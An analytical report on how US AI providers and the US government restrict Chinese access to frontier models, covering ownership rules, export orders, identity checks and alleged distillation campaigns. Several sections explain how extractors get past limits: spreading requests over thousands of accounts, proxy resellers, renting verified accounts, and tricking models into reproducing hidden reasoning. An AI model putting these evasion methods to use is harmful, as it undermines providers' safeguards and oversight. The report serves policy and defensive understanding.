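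A firm that is 49% owned by a Chinese company is harder to classify. The stake is below Anthropic's threshold, but the policy also covers control by other means. If the Chinese shareholder appoints most of the board and dozens of passive investors hold the remaining 51%, Anthropic could reasonably treat the firm as Chinese-controlled. If a German manufacturer holds the 51% and runs the business, the firm is probably eligible. Two unrelated Chinese shareholders with 30% each would together hold a majority, and the new policy's reference to people or organisations in unsupported regions suggests that Anthropic would add their stakes.

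The BLADE Act's ownership threshold is slightly lower than Anthropic's, because the bill would also cover a subsidiary that a listed extractor owns exactly half of. A venture split equally between a Chinese and a German company would meet the bill's threshold but not Anthropic's, so its access to Claude would depend on who controls it.

The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026), from a Russian technology site, explains that Russian citizenship alone doesn't exclude someone who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local company. By the same reasoning, a Chinese citizen who works for an American-owned company in Chicago should be able to use Claude. But an American in Chicago whose employer is headquartered in Beijing can't use Claude through that employer.

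Enforcement may not always match the policy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some users said they lost their accounts after verifying their identity with a Chinese passport, while others said they still had access. These are self-reports, and a closure could have had another cause, such as an earlier login from China. But a passport is easier to check than a home address or an employer's shareholders, so there is a real risk that reviewers will rely on nationality instead.

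A German consultant who spends two weeks in Shanghai and connects through her employer's VPN in Frankfurt breaks Anthropic's policy, which bars use in unsupported regions regardless of where the user normally lives. Anthropic probably never finds out, because it sees a German customer with a German address. A resident of Lyon whose VPN happens to route traffic through an unsupported region follows the policy but appears to break it. Access from such a region can lead to an identity check, which at least lets him show where he lives.

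### The US order on Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the US government imposed a much stricter restriction on Anthropic than any the company had chosen for itself. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to send the company a letter ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that this applied "whether inside or outside the United States". A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter.

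The order cited national security. RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) says the order reportedly came after Amazon told the administration about a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) that worked on Mythos 5. The White House then became concerned about China's access to the model. This account rests on press reports, but if it is right, the immediate cause was a failed safeguard rather than a distillation campaign.

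Nationality is a different test from location, establishment or control. Under the order, a French engineer in Ohio lost access to the models, as did Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order's reported terms did not exclude an American working in Shanghai, although Anthropic's regional policy did. US export law has long treated releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the approach was familiar to defence contractors, but it was new to a company with a mass-market AI product.

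Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, Americans included, to ensure it complied. It presumably had no quick way to sort customers by nationality, since a billing address doesn't show citizenship and a business account may have hundreds of users whom Anthropic has never identified. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish users' nationality.

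The restriction lasted 18 days. On 30 June Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the export controls (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). It restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Anthropic's reaction shows how much a company's caution depends on whether it is liable for mistakes. If a Chinese-owned firm gets past Anthropic's ownership rule, Anthropic can close the account when it finds out, and it has broken no law merely by failing to enforce its own policy. Under an export order, Anthropic itself can break the law by serving a prohibited user. US law allows civil penalties even for unintentional export violations, and criminal penalties for wilful ones. A company facing those penalties has good reason to cut off many legitimate users to avoid serving a few prohibited ones.

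A government can also bind every provider at once, which no company can do. Anthropic's ownership rule left Chinese-owned firms free to buy from OpenAI and Google. The June order covered only two models from one company, so it did not use this advantage. An order that covered all frontier models and restricted access by ownership instead of nationality would address the Singapore subsidiaries more directly, without restricting the French engineer.

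### The customers that Chinese providers wanted

Chinese companies have used each restriction to recruit customers. When OpenAI announced its 2024 block, Alibaba and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI posted notices encouraging developers to switch to their products, according to BNN Bloomberg. The state newspaper China Daily presented the block as an opportunity. Zhang (2024), in *OpenAI's closed door boost to local LLM developers*, acknowledged that the block might hurt Chinese start-ups that had built on OpenAI's API, but argued that it could push domestic companies to innovate.

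Zhipu, now better known as Z.ai, made a broader appeal during the Fable and Mythos shutdown, when customers everywhere had lost access. It released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Fortune (2026) reports that on social media the company contrasted its approach with a time when "some frontier models can suddenly become unavailable". A customer that runs a model on its own computers keeps access to it when a provider or a government changes the rules.

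Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% that Monday. The rise is poor evidence of how many customers switched, because investors were also reacting to the new model.

Some excluded customers can replace Claude more easily than others. A company that wants a chatbot for its online shop can probably use a Chinese model instead. A developer that wants Claude's answers as training data has much less use for a substitute, because it is trying to acquire abilities that the available alternatives may lack. The customers that the restrictions are meant to exclude may therefore have the strongest reason to get around them, and some do so through proxy resellers.

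In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on advanced AI technologies that could restrict the release of the most capable Chinese models as downloadable weights. The proposal is open for public consultation until 15 November. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the proposed thresholds include models with at least two trillion parameters and models among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The controls would not cover access to certain services through APIs and websites. Foreign customers who chose a Chinese model because nobody could withdraw it might then have to use its successor through a provider that can cut off their access.

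## Identity checks and the price of an account

A rule against Chinese-owned customers does little to stop an applicant who gives a false name, so a provider enforcing the rule has to check what applicants tell it. Identity checks also make each account more expensive to open, and an extractor that keeps losing accounts has to pay again for each replacement.

### What each check proves

Almost every paying customer supplies a payment card. A successful charge shows that the card is real and that the applicant has its details. The bank has usually identified the cardholder, but the AI provider does not learn whether the cardholder is the person who will use the account.

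A phone check shows only that the applicant can read a code sent to a particular number. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, developers have to pass one to create their first API key, but not later ones. OpenAI no longer requires one to open a ChatGPT account.

A passport and a live selfie are stronger evidence. If the document is genuine and the faces match, a real person with that name took part in the check. The provider still doesn't know who employs that person or who will use the account next week. Company records can also be genuine without revealing a foreign parent, as with the Singapore subsidiaries.

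Providers may also ask what a customer plans to do. The answer proves nothing at first, since anyone can claim to run a translation agency, but the provider can later compare it with the customer's traffic. If a customer that claimed to be a translation agency sends 200,000 competition mathematics problems, it probably lied about its plans.

### OpenAI's verification of organisations

OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025. Developers had to submit a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* (2025). Verification gave them access to what OpenAI called its "most advanced models and capabilities", although Singh noted in Business Standard that not every organisation would qualify. OpenAI said it wanted to reduce unsafe use by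 a small minority of developers.

OpenAI requires an identity check, a business check or both for some products, features and models, but its current instructions, *API Organization Verification*, do not name the models. The identity check requires an original physical document and may require a selfie. For the business check, an organisation gives its legal name, address, an official number if OpenAI requests one, and its activities or intended use of OpenAI. OpenAI may compare these details with registration or tax records.

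OpenAI now lets each person verify only one account or organisation. This limit is probably a bigger obstacle to extraction than the document check. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, though no other source is given for that count. To verify that many accounts with OpenAI within a year, an operator would have needed IDs from about 6,000 people under the earlier 90-day rule, which allowed each person about four verifications a year, and would need IDs from about 24,000 people under the present limit.

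An applicant whom OpenAI rejects for verification keeps the access it already had. An extractor that can make do with the models open to unverified customers may never have to submit an ID, unless OpenAI asks for one. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally requires users to prove they are eligible for its services.

Verification can also exclude honest developers. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a developer seeking access to GPT-5 reports uploading an ID, taking a selfie and seeing a message that the check had succeeded. The status then showed "Identity rejected", with no way to retry. This is one person's account, but it fits OpenAI's statement that nobody can manually override a result. A solo developer has no other identity to submit after a rejection,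 while an operator who has bought several can try another.

OpenAI discovered a campaign to extract hidden reasoning from its models in July 2026. It disclosed the campaign on 30 September and said it had since strengthened its registration controls, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026). *Anthropic và OpenAI chặn chưng cất dữ liệu*, from the Vietnamese business site CafeF, describes the aim as stopping the same groups from repeatedly opening new accounts. Neither outlet reports what new applicants must now provide or which models the change affects. OpenAI has a reason to withhold these details, because publishing them would help extractors prepare.

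### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a photo ID and a live selfie in mid-April 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Rolls Out Government ID & Live Selfie KYC Verification For Claude*. The contractor Persona collects and stores the images. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users may see a request when they access "certain capabilities", during routine integrity checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Anthropic does not name the capabilities. Organisations must supply their legal name, address and registration number, and a person's ID.

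Anthropic also revised its privacy policy to cover these checks from 8 July. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that the revision applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, but not to the business plans or the API. API accounts are the most convenient for automated collection, so this left a gap that the separate check on organisations may partly fill.

Techzine suggested that Anthropic might want the checks so it could bring back Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had just withdrawn under the US order. NDTV's *Why Anthropic May Ask You For Your Government ID, Biometric Data* reports that Thariq Shihipar, who works on Anthropic's coding product, denied any connection. The checks began about two months before the order, which supports his denial. According to NDTV, Anthropic wanted to let users appeal when it flagged their accounts as possibly fraudulent,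 instead of banning them outright.

The timing of an identity check affects who has to complete it. When OpenAI requires an ID to unlock a model, every developer who wants that model has to provide one. Checking only flagged accounts spares most customers, but it doesn't affect an extractor until the provider notices something suspicious.

By February 2026, Anthropic had tightened its vetting of educational accounts, security-research programmes and start-ups. It described these as the routes people most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, but its announcement did not specify what applicants must show or which models they could use. Price may be part of the appeal, because AI companies often give students and start-ups discounts or free credits, which make an account cheaper to lose. Security researchers may also get permission to send requests that a model would otherwise refuse.

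### The comparison with banks

The Free Press Journal likens Anthropic's checks to the "know your customer" (KYC) process at a bank. Before opening an account, a US bank must collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify who the customer is. For a company, it must generally also identify at least one person who controls the business and anyone who owns 25% or more, a lower threshold than the 50% in Anthropic's ownership rule. The bank then has to watch for suspicious transactions and report them to the Treasury.

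In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed similar duties for American cloud companies, under an order President Trump had signed three years earlier. The companies would have to verify the identities of foreign customers and their owners, record how those customers paid, and make sure that foreign resellers ran equivalent checks. The proposal covered services that let customers run software they choose, so a company that only provides access to its own model would probably fall outside it.

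CafeF reports that, since 19 November 2026, a newer US rule has required overseas data centres to have a licence to supply substantial computing power to companies headquartered in China. Cloud operators therefore need to find out where their customers are headquartered.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants to extend customer checks to routing services, which sell access to many companies' models through a single API and can hide the end customer from the model's provider. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) recommends that the Commerce Department put foreign routing services on the Entity List if they lack adequate know-your-customer (KYC) controls and have been used for extraction.

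The comparison with banking is limited, partly because the law treats the two industries differently. Banks face penalties for failing to check their customers, and their competitors have the same duties. AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much to ask of customers, so a strict company can lose customers to a less strict one. The Free Press Journal reported that after Anthropic introduced its checks, some users said they were switching to competitors.

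A bank can also freeze money that is still in an account, whereas an AI company cannot take back an answer it has already given. And people have more reason to protect a bank account than an AI subscription. Someone who lets a stranger use her bank account risks her savings and possibly prosecution for money laundering, while someone who lends out her Claude account mainly risks losing the subscription.

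An AI company has an advantage over a bank because it can often read what a customer asks its model to do, while a bank sees little more than amounts and recipients. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that companies should look for abnormal behaviour as well as checking IDs. She warned that relying on a "front-door lock" would give them a false sense of security.

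### What lost accounts cost an extractor

An extractor pays for its tokens and also for the accounts it loses. A simple formula gives the second cost:

Extra cost per million tokens = cost of an account ÷ millions of tokens it yields before closure

The cost of an account includes documents, telephone numbers, labour and anything the extractor pays a supplier. Suppose an account costs $20 and yields 5 million tokens before the provider closes it (both numbers are invented). The account then adds $4 to the cost of each million tokens. If the provider closes it after 0.2 million tokens, the account adds $100 per million. The table extends the example with more invented numbers.

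| Cost of an account | Extra cost per million tokens if closed after 5 million | If closed after 1 million | If closed after 0.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $4 | $20 | $100 |
| $100 | $20 | $100 | $500 |

Making accounts five times as expensive and closing them 25 times sooner raises the extra cost 125-fold, from $4 to $500. Neither measure works well alone, because an extractor can lose thousands of free accounts at no cost, and the price of an expensive account becomes trivial when spread over enough tokens if the account stays open indefinitely. How quickly a provider closes accounts used for extraction depends on how well it detects them.

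CNAS cites Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges in the campaigns Anthropic reported in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. That is about 6 million to 17 million tokens for each of the 24,000 accounts. At the invented price of $20 per account, lost accounts would have added only $1.20 to $3.20 to the cost of each million tokens.

The July campaign against OpenAI looks very different. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users, or about four each. If those requests were as long as the exchanges in Lambert's estimate, a $20 account would have added roughly $200 to $530 to the cost of each million tokens. The added cost would be lower if the operators used free ChatGPT accounts, which could cost them much less than $20 each. They may also have spread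 their requests thinly to avoid notice, so the low number per account doesn't show that OpenAI closed accounts faster than Anthropic.

Large developers can probably afford $20 an account. OpenAI says it takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. At $20 each, replacing 10,000 accounts a week would cost all the operators together about $10 million a year. CafeF reports that Moonshot alone had agreed to spend $150 million renting computing power in Indonesia before it cancelled the deal. At $200 an account, the total would be about $100 million a year, which would be much harder to ignore.

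Some proxy resellers already budget for account closures. CNAS found that CloseAI, which claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, lists a "ban cost" alongside its ordinary operating expenses.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula's biggest omission is genuine accounts that their owners rent out or share. The formula assumes that an extractor must open a new account each time it loses one, but the owner of a rented account has already passed the provider's checks. A CafeF headline on 26 November 2026 described a trend for renting Claude accounts to foreign customers and warned that people could break the law without realising it. A headline is weak evidence of how common this is, but the incentive is clear, since a student who uses her subscription for an hour a day can sell the rest of her allowance.

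The rent for a verified account depends mainly on what the owner would lose if the provider closed it. A stricter ID check does not raise the rent much, because the owner passes the check honestly. A limit of one verified account per person might raise it more, since an owner who loses an account can't simply verify another.

A reseller can also split the cost of an account among its customers. If ordinary users pay $18 towards a $20 account before the provider closes it, an extractor using the same account has to cover only the remaining $2.

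Some extractors don't need their own account. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), foreign actors have bought logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. Others can use credentials stolen from someone who has already passed the identity checks and who may be billed for the use. CNAS describes a lawsuit Microsoft filed in December 2024 against a service that resold stolen credentials for OpenAI's models on Azure, although its customers used them to make sexual deepfakes.

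The formula also treats every token as equally useful. Researchers told the Chinese technology site 36Kr that data they could once collect in one attempt now took up to ten attempts, according to CafeF. If only a tenth of the tokens are usable, the $4 in the first example becomes $40, and the extractor also pays for the discarded tokens. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic adds to that expense by billing persistent abusers for queries it blocks.

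Finally, the formula leaves out honest customers, who may pay more per token than an extractor does. If opening an account took $100 worth of documents and effort, that would add $20 per million tokens for an extractor that obtained 5 million tokens, and $2,000 per million for a student who used 50,000 tokens on one essay.

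## Extraction through many accounts and resellers

Accounts are cheap, so a developer that wants a lot of data from a model can use thousands at once and get around any limit that applies to each account separately. If a provider allows each account 200 requests a day, a developer with 20,000 accounts can send 4 million a day without exceeding the limit on any account. To hold that developer to 4,000 requests a day, the provider would have to limit every account to one request every five days, which no honest customer would accept.

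Holding many accounts also reduces the effect of a ban. Closing one account out of 20,000 removes 0.005% of the operator's capacity. To reduce that capacity substantially, the provider has to find the whole group, which is harder when an intermediary runs the accounts for many customers.

### What a proxy reseller does

When a customer sends a request to a proxy reseller, the reseller forwards it through one of the accounts in its pool and returns the answer. The provider sees the account but doesn't learn who sent the request. Since the reseller chooses the account for each request, it can spread one customer's requests across thousands of accounts, and one account can carry requests from many unrelated people. Anthropic and US agencies call these services "transfer stations".

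Many customers only want to use the model. Cheng interviewed one of them, Xiaopai Liu, for *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*. Liu runs an AI image generator and usually needs the allowance of six or seven top-tier Claude subscriptions. Anthropic does not serve users in China, and by Liu's count it has closed almost 20 of his accounts, including some he had bought from account sellers.

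The sellers recruit people in countries where Anthropic offers Claude. An Indonesian student told Cheng that each completed job paid about $3, which she split with the person she had recruited to do it. One online shop charges $20 for an identity check, on top of a monthly fee.

Liu gets around Anthropic's regional rule to use Claude for programming rather than to collect training data. Anthropic could still class his accounts as fraudulent, so a count of fraudulent accounts doesn't show how many were used for extraction. Users like Liu and people extracting training data can also buy accounts from the same suppliers. A broker told Cheng that some people order one or two accounts, while operators of proxies and account pools order in batches.

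An extractor's repetitive questions are harder to spot when they are mixed with ordinary customers' varied ones. In February 2026 Anthropic described a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction traffic with unrelated requests.

### The accusations of early 2026

In its February memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect the outputs of US models automatically. It also said they had evaded its access restrictions through third-party routers that hid where requests came from, according to Just Security. Google published a report on distillation the same month. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* groups that report with OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures as evidence of systematic campaigns by Chinese companies.

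On 23 February Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 (less than 1% of the total) to DeepSeek, the best known of the three developers.

Anthropic outlined how it identified each developer. The DeepSeek accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used metadata (technical information attached to the requests) to trace them to particular researchers at the company. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, and their metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic identified MiniMax from metadata and infrastructure, and compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic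 to it within 24 hours. In some cases, unnamed industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

A match with a named researcher is stronger evidence than timing, because any heavy user of Claude might rush to try a new version. But Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records, so outsiders can't judge how good the matches were.

The White House made a similar accusation in April. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes the phrase "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" from Kratsios's memo. The phrase fits the total Anthropic published two months earlier, so it may not be independent evidence.

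### Alibaba's 26 exchanges a day

On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee about a larger campaign. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, of generating over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* (The Next Web) adds that the operators targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, which a model uses to plan and carry out long tasks.

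The letter's figures give a surprisingly low rate for each account:

28.8 million exchanges ÷ 25,000 accounts ≈ 1,150 exchanges per account

1,150 exchanges ÷ 45 days ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

The accounts together averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 26 per account. A programmer could exceed that in a morning, because a coding tool may send a new request each time it reads a file or runs a test. A cap of 100 exchanges a day on each account would have allowed 2.5 million a day in total, almost four times what the operators used.

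The average holds only if every account lasted the full 45 days, which is unlikely. If Anthropic closed the typical account after nine days, that account would have had about 130 exchanges a day, and only about 5,000 accounts would have been open at any time. Even that rate might not look unusual for a busy programmer.

Anthropic sent the letter ahead of a hearing on AI and used it to support government action against extraction. It said the campaigns turned American investment into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors", according to Risky Business' *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The figures come from a company trying to persuade Congress of the scale of the problem, though they may well be accurate. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

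### The September count

In September Anthropic published exchange counts for five Chinese developers, totaling about 190 million. It also accused SenseTime and MiniMax but gave no count for either. For four of the developers it reported how many accounts were behind a particular episode, which lets readers calculate an average rate.

| Developer | Exchanges and period | Episode with a known number of accounts | Average per account per day |
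|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July | Nearly 3 million a day at the peak, from over 3,500 accounts | About 860 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million, May to July | Almost 300,000 in 10 days, through 5,380 accounts | About 6 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | None | Unknown |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 770,609 in 10 days, through 273 accounts | About 280 |
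| Xiaomi | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 in 20 days, through over 1,500 accounts | About 13 |

A provider could notice a single account that makes 860 exchanges a day, an average of one every 100 seconds around the clock, but six a day looks like light personal use.

Adding the 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter to the September total would count some twice, because both periods include May and early June. If Alibaba spread the exchanges in the letter evenly, about 23 million of them fell in the overlap. That leaves about 128 million of the September total for the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, or 2.3 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Either Alibaba greatly expanded its campaign after the period in the letter, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

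When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool it had in reserve. Anthropic found that some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so tracing an account to one developer does not establish who sent each request.

### Relayed queries and bought conversations

Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as if its own Kimi model had written them. These account for the 300,000 requests in the ten-day episode. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with requests from some customers who used its models through coding tools.

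Relaying a request amounts to secret resale. It becomes distillation if the developer also saves the answer and trains on it. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of the answers. Customers also lost control of their data. One Kimi user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. A DeepSeek customer's requests exposed live credentials for a Russian government database.

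According to Anthropic, Xiaomi kept answering users with its own models but saved their conversations and replayed them to Claude to produce training data. Real conversations give an extractor varied prompts that it would otherwise have to write. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one model partly to collect such conversations, because most of the traffic to Claude began just as the trial was ending. The timing fits that explanation, but companies also offer free trials for commercial reasons.

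A developer can also buy transcripts of past conversations. Some resellers keep copies of the exchanges they handle and sell them, often without the users' knowledge. Anthropic says that SenseTime's training data included transcripts from outside vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries. Such a buyer doesn't have to send Claude any requests, so it needs no account and faces no identity check. The provider sees only the original users' requests and has no obvious way to count how many transcripts were later sold.

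MiniMax allegedly set up its own reseller through a shell company. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to harvest conversations, partly because the service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones. A simpler explanation for that selection is that people in China can get Chinese models directly and need a reseller only for American ones. The hidden link to MiniMax is more suspicious, but Anthropic did not publish its evidence for it.

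Even when a developer is collecting data for training, the number of exchanges may differ from the number of training examples. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges during a ten-day period to Zhipu, but Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already extracted. The total of 190 million is therefore a better measure of how much these developers used Claude than of how much training data they gained.

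### The joint advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed government accusations on 8 September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and say that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. "Billions" is a loose figure, since Lambert estimated hundreds of billions for the February campaigns alone.

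The agencies also describe account pools that a developer can run without an outside reseller. StepFun allegedly spread its work across a pool of employees' accounts, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that pools of premium accounts help companies avoid usage limits. These pools can also save money, because a subscription usually costs a flat monthly fee, while API customers pay for every token.

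The dates in the section on DeepSeek are inconsistent. The NSA, CISA and FBI list 12 models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Both came out after the period the agencies give, and months after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At most three of the 12 were available when R1 came out: GPT-4, GPT-4o, and "GPT-4 Mini", if the agencies mean GPT-4o mini.

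The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.1 and V3.2 later that year, so it could have trained V3.2 on outputs from both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that case, the list of models could be right and the dates wrong. The agencies may also have combined evidence from several campaigns under two familiar names. Either way, the list is poor evidence that the original R1 was trained on Claude's outputs, because every Claude model on it is newer than R1.

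The dates also weaken the agencies' criticism of DeepSeek's costs. The agencies call the company's figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. But the figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on the original V3, and most of the listed models came too late to help train that model. The report also said that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. SecureWorld notes that the agencies gave no independent cost estimate.

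The list of Moonshot's extraction targets includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. This is puzzling because Moonshot could have run the model without an account or a reseller.

The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Kratsios had already made a similar accusation. Moonshot would have had little time, because the US order in June meant that Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. That might be enough for a late stage of training. Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot's use of Claude at length but mentions mainly Opus models, so it provides little support for the claim about Fable.

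Some of the agencies' evidence comes from the companies. SecureWorld reports that the advisory cites industry disclosures of proxy networks with tens of thousands of accounts. The advisory also repeats Anthropic's February account that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours. The agencies may have intelligence they can't publish, but readers can't tell which claims rest on it.

The agencies say only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) distinguishes awareness from direction. SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the state had directed or coordinated the companies.

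### What outsiders have checked

Outsiders have tested part of one case, the July campaign against OpenAI. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI says operators manipulated its models into reproducing hidden reasoning, without breaking its encryption. The July peak involved over 4,000 users, but OpenAI later found related activity among more than 15,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

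Tom's Hardware reports that in early July independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning in tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The providers acknowledged the findings, and the researchers could not repeat the attacks afterwards. Their work confirms that this kind of extraction was possible when OpenAI says it took place. Anthropic separately accuses Moonshot of recovering Claude's hidden reasoning by a similar method. The researchers did not investigate who was behind the traffic.

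OpenAI attributes a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but is not sure that all the operators belonged to one group. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that the campaign helped to train Kimi K3. But the traffic peaked on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after K3's release, so only the smaller volume of requests in early July could have contributed.

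Moonshot denied in July that it had created K3 through distillation. According to The Next Web, none of the six companies in the joint advisory responded to requests for comment, although a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the Ministry of Commerce said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. The agencies don't dispute that distillation can be legitimate, so the ministry's reply does not address their complaint about disguised access.

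The accused companies' denials are as hard to check as the accusations. Providers hold the account records, and publishing them could expose customers and show extractors what to hide. The Chinese developers hold the training data, which they have commercial reasons to keep secret. An independent auditor with access to both could compare them, but nobody appears to have done this for these campaigns.

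An American case offers more direct evidence, from the developer's side. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models, according to an OpenAI statement described in Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Nobody had to infer the purpose of the requests from traffic records.

In October The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to train their latest models. Its sources said the two developers had turned to OpenAI after Anthropic tightened its defences. Anthropic says those defences sharply reduced extraction from Claude. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that the claims rely largely on anonymous sources and that nobody has independently published server logs,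 account records or training data to support them. Similar answers from the Chinese models and Astra wouldn't prove the claims either, because models can also learn the same habits from public text, much of which AI systems now write.

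## Detecting coordinated accounts

A provider looking for extraction can judge each request separately, examine all of an account's requests together, or examine traffic across many accounts. Suppose a developer wants 100,000 worked solutions to programming problems and spreads the job over 5,000 accounts. Each request is an ordinary programming question, and each account sends only 20. The provider has to compare accounts to discover that thousands of apparently unrelated customers are working through the same list.

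### What providers look for

Some attempts to obtain hidden reasoning are obvious from a single request. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that some extractors told Claude to repeat its reasoning character by character. One laboratory tested 12,000 requests, each with a different trick.

According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, the company combines classifiers and other technical protections with investigations of coordinated distillation attempts. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that some classifiers check customers' inputs and others check the model's outputs. The output checks include data that the model passes to other software tools, because hidden reasoning could leak there too.

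A provider can look at the volume, subject and repetition of an account's requests. Anthropic has also built "behavioral fingerprinting" systems, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026). A behavioural fingerprint is a profile of how someone uses an account. It can include the account's active hours, the software that sends its requests and how closely one prompt resembles the next.

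OpenAI looks for signals in both requests and accounts to find campaigns spread over many accounts. When it confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network, as OKDIARIO reports.

### How account linking works

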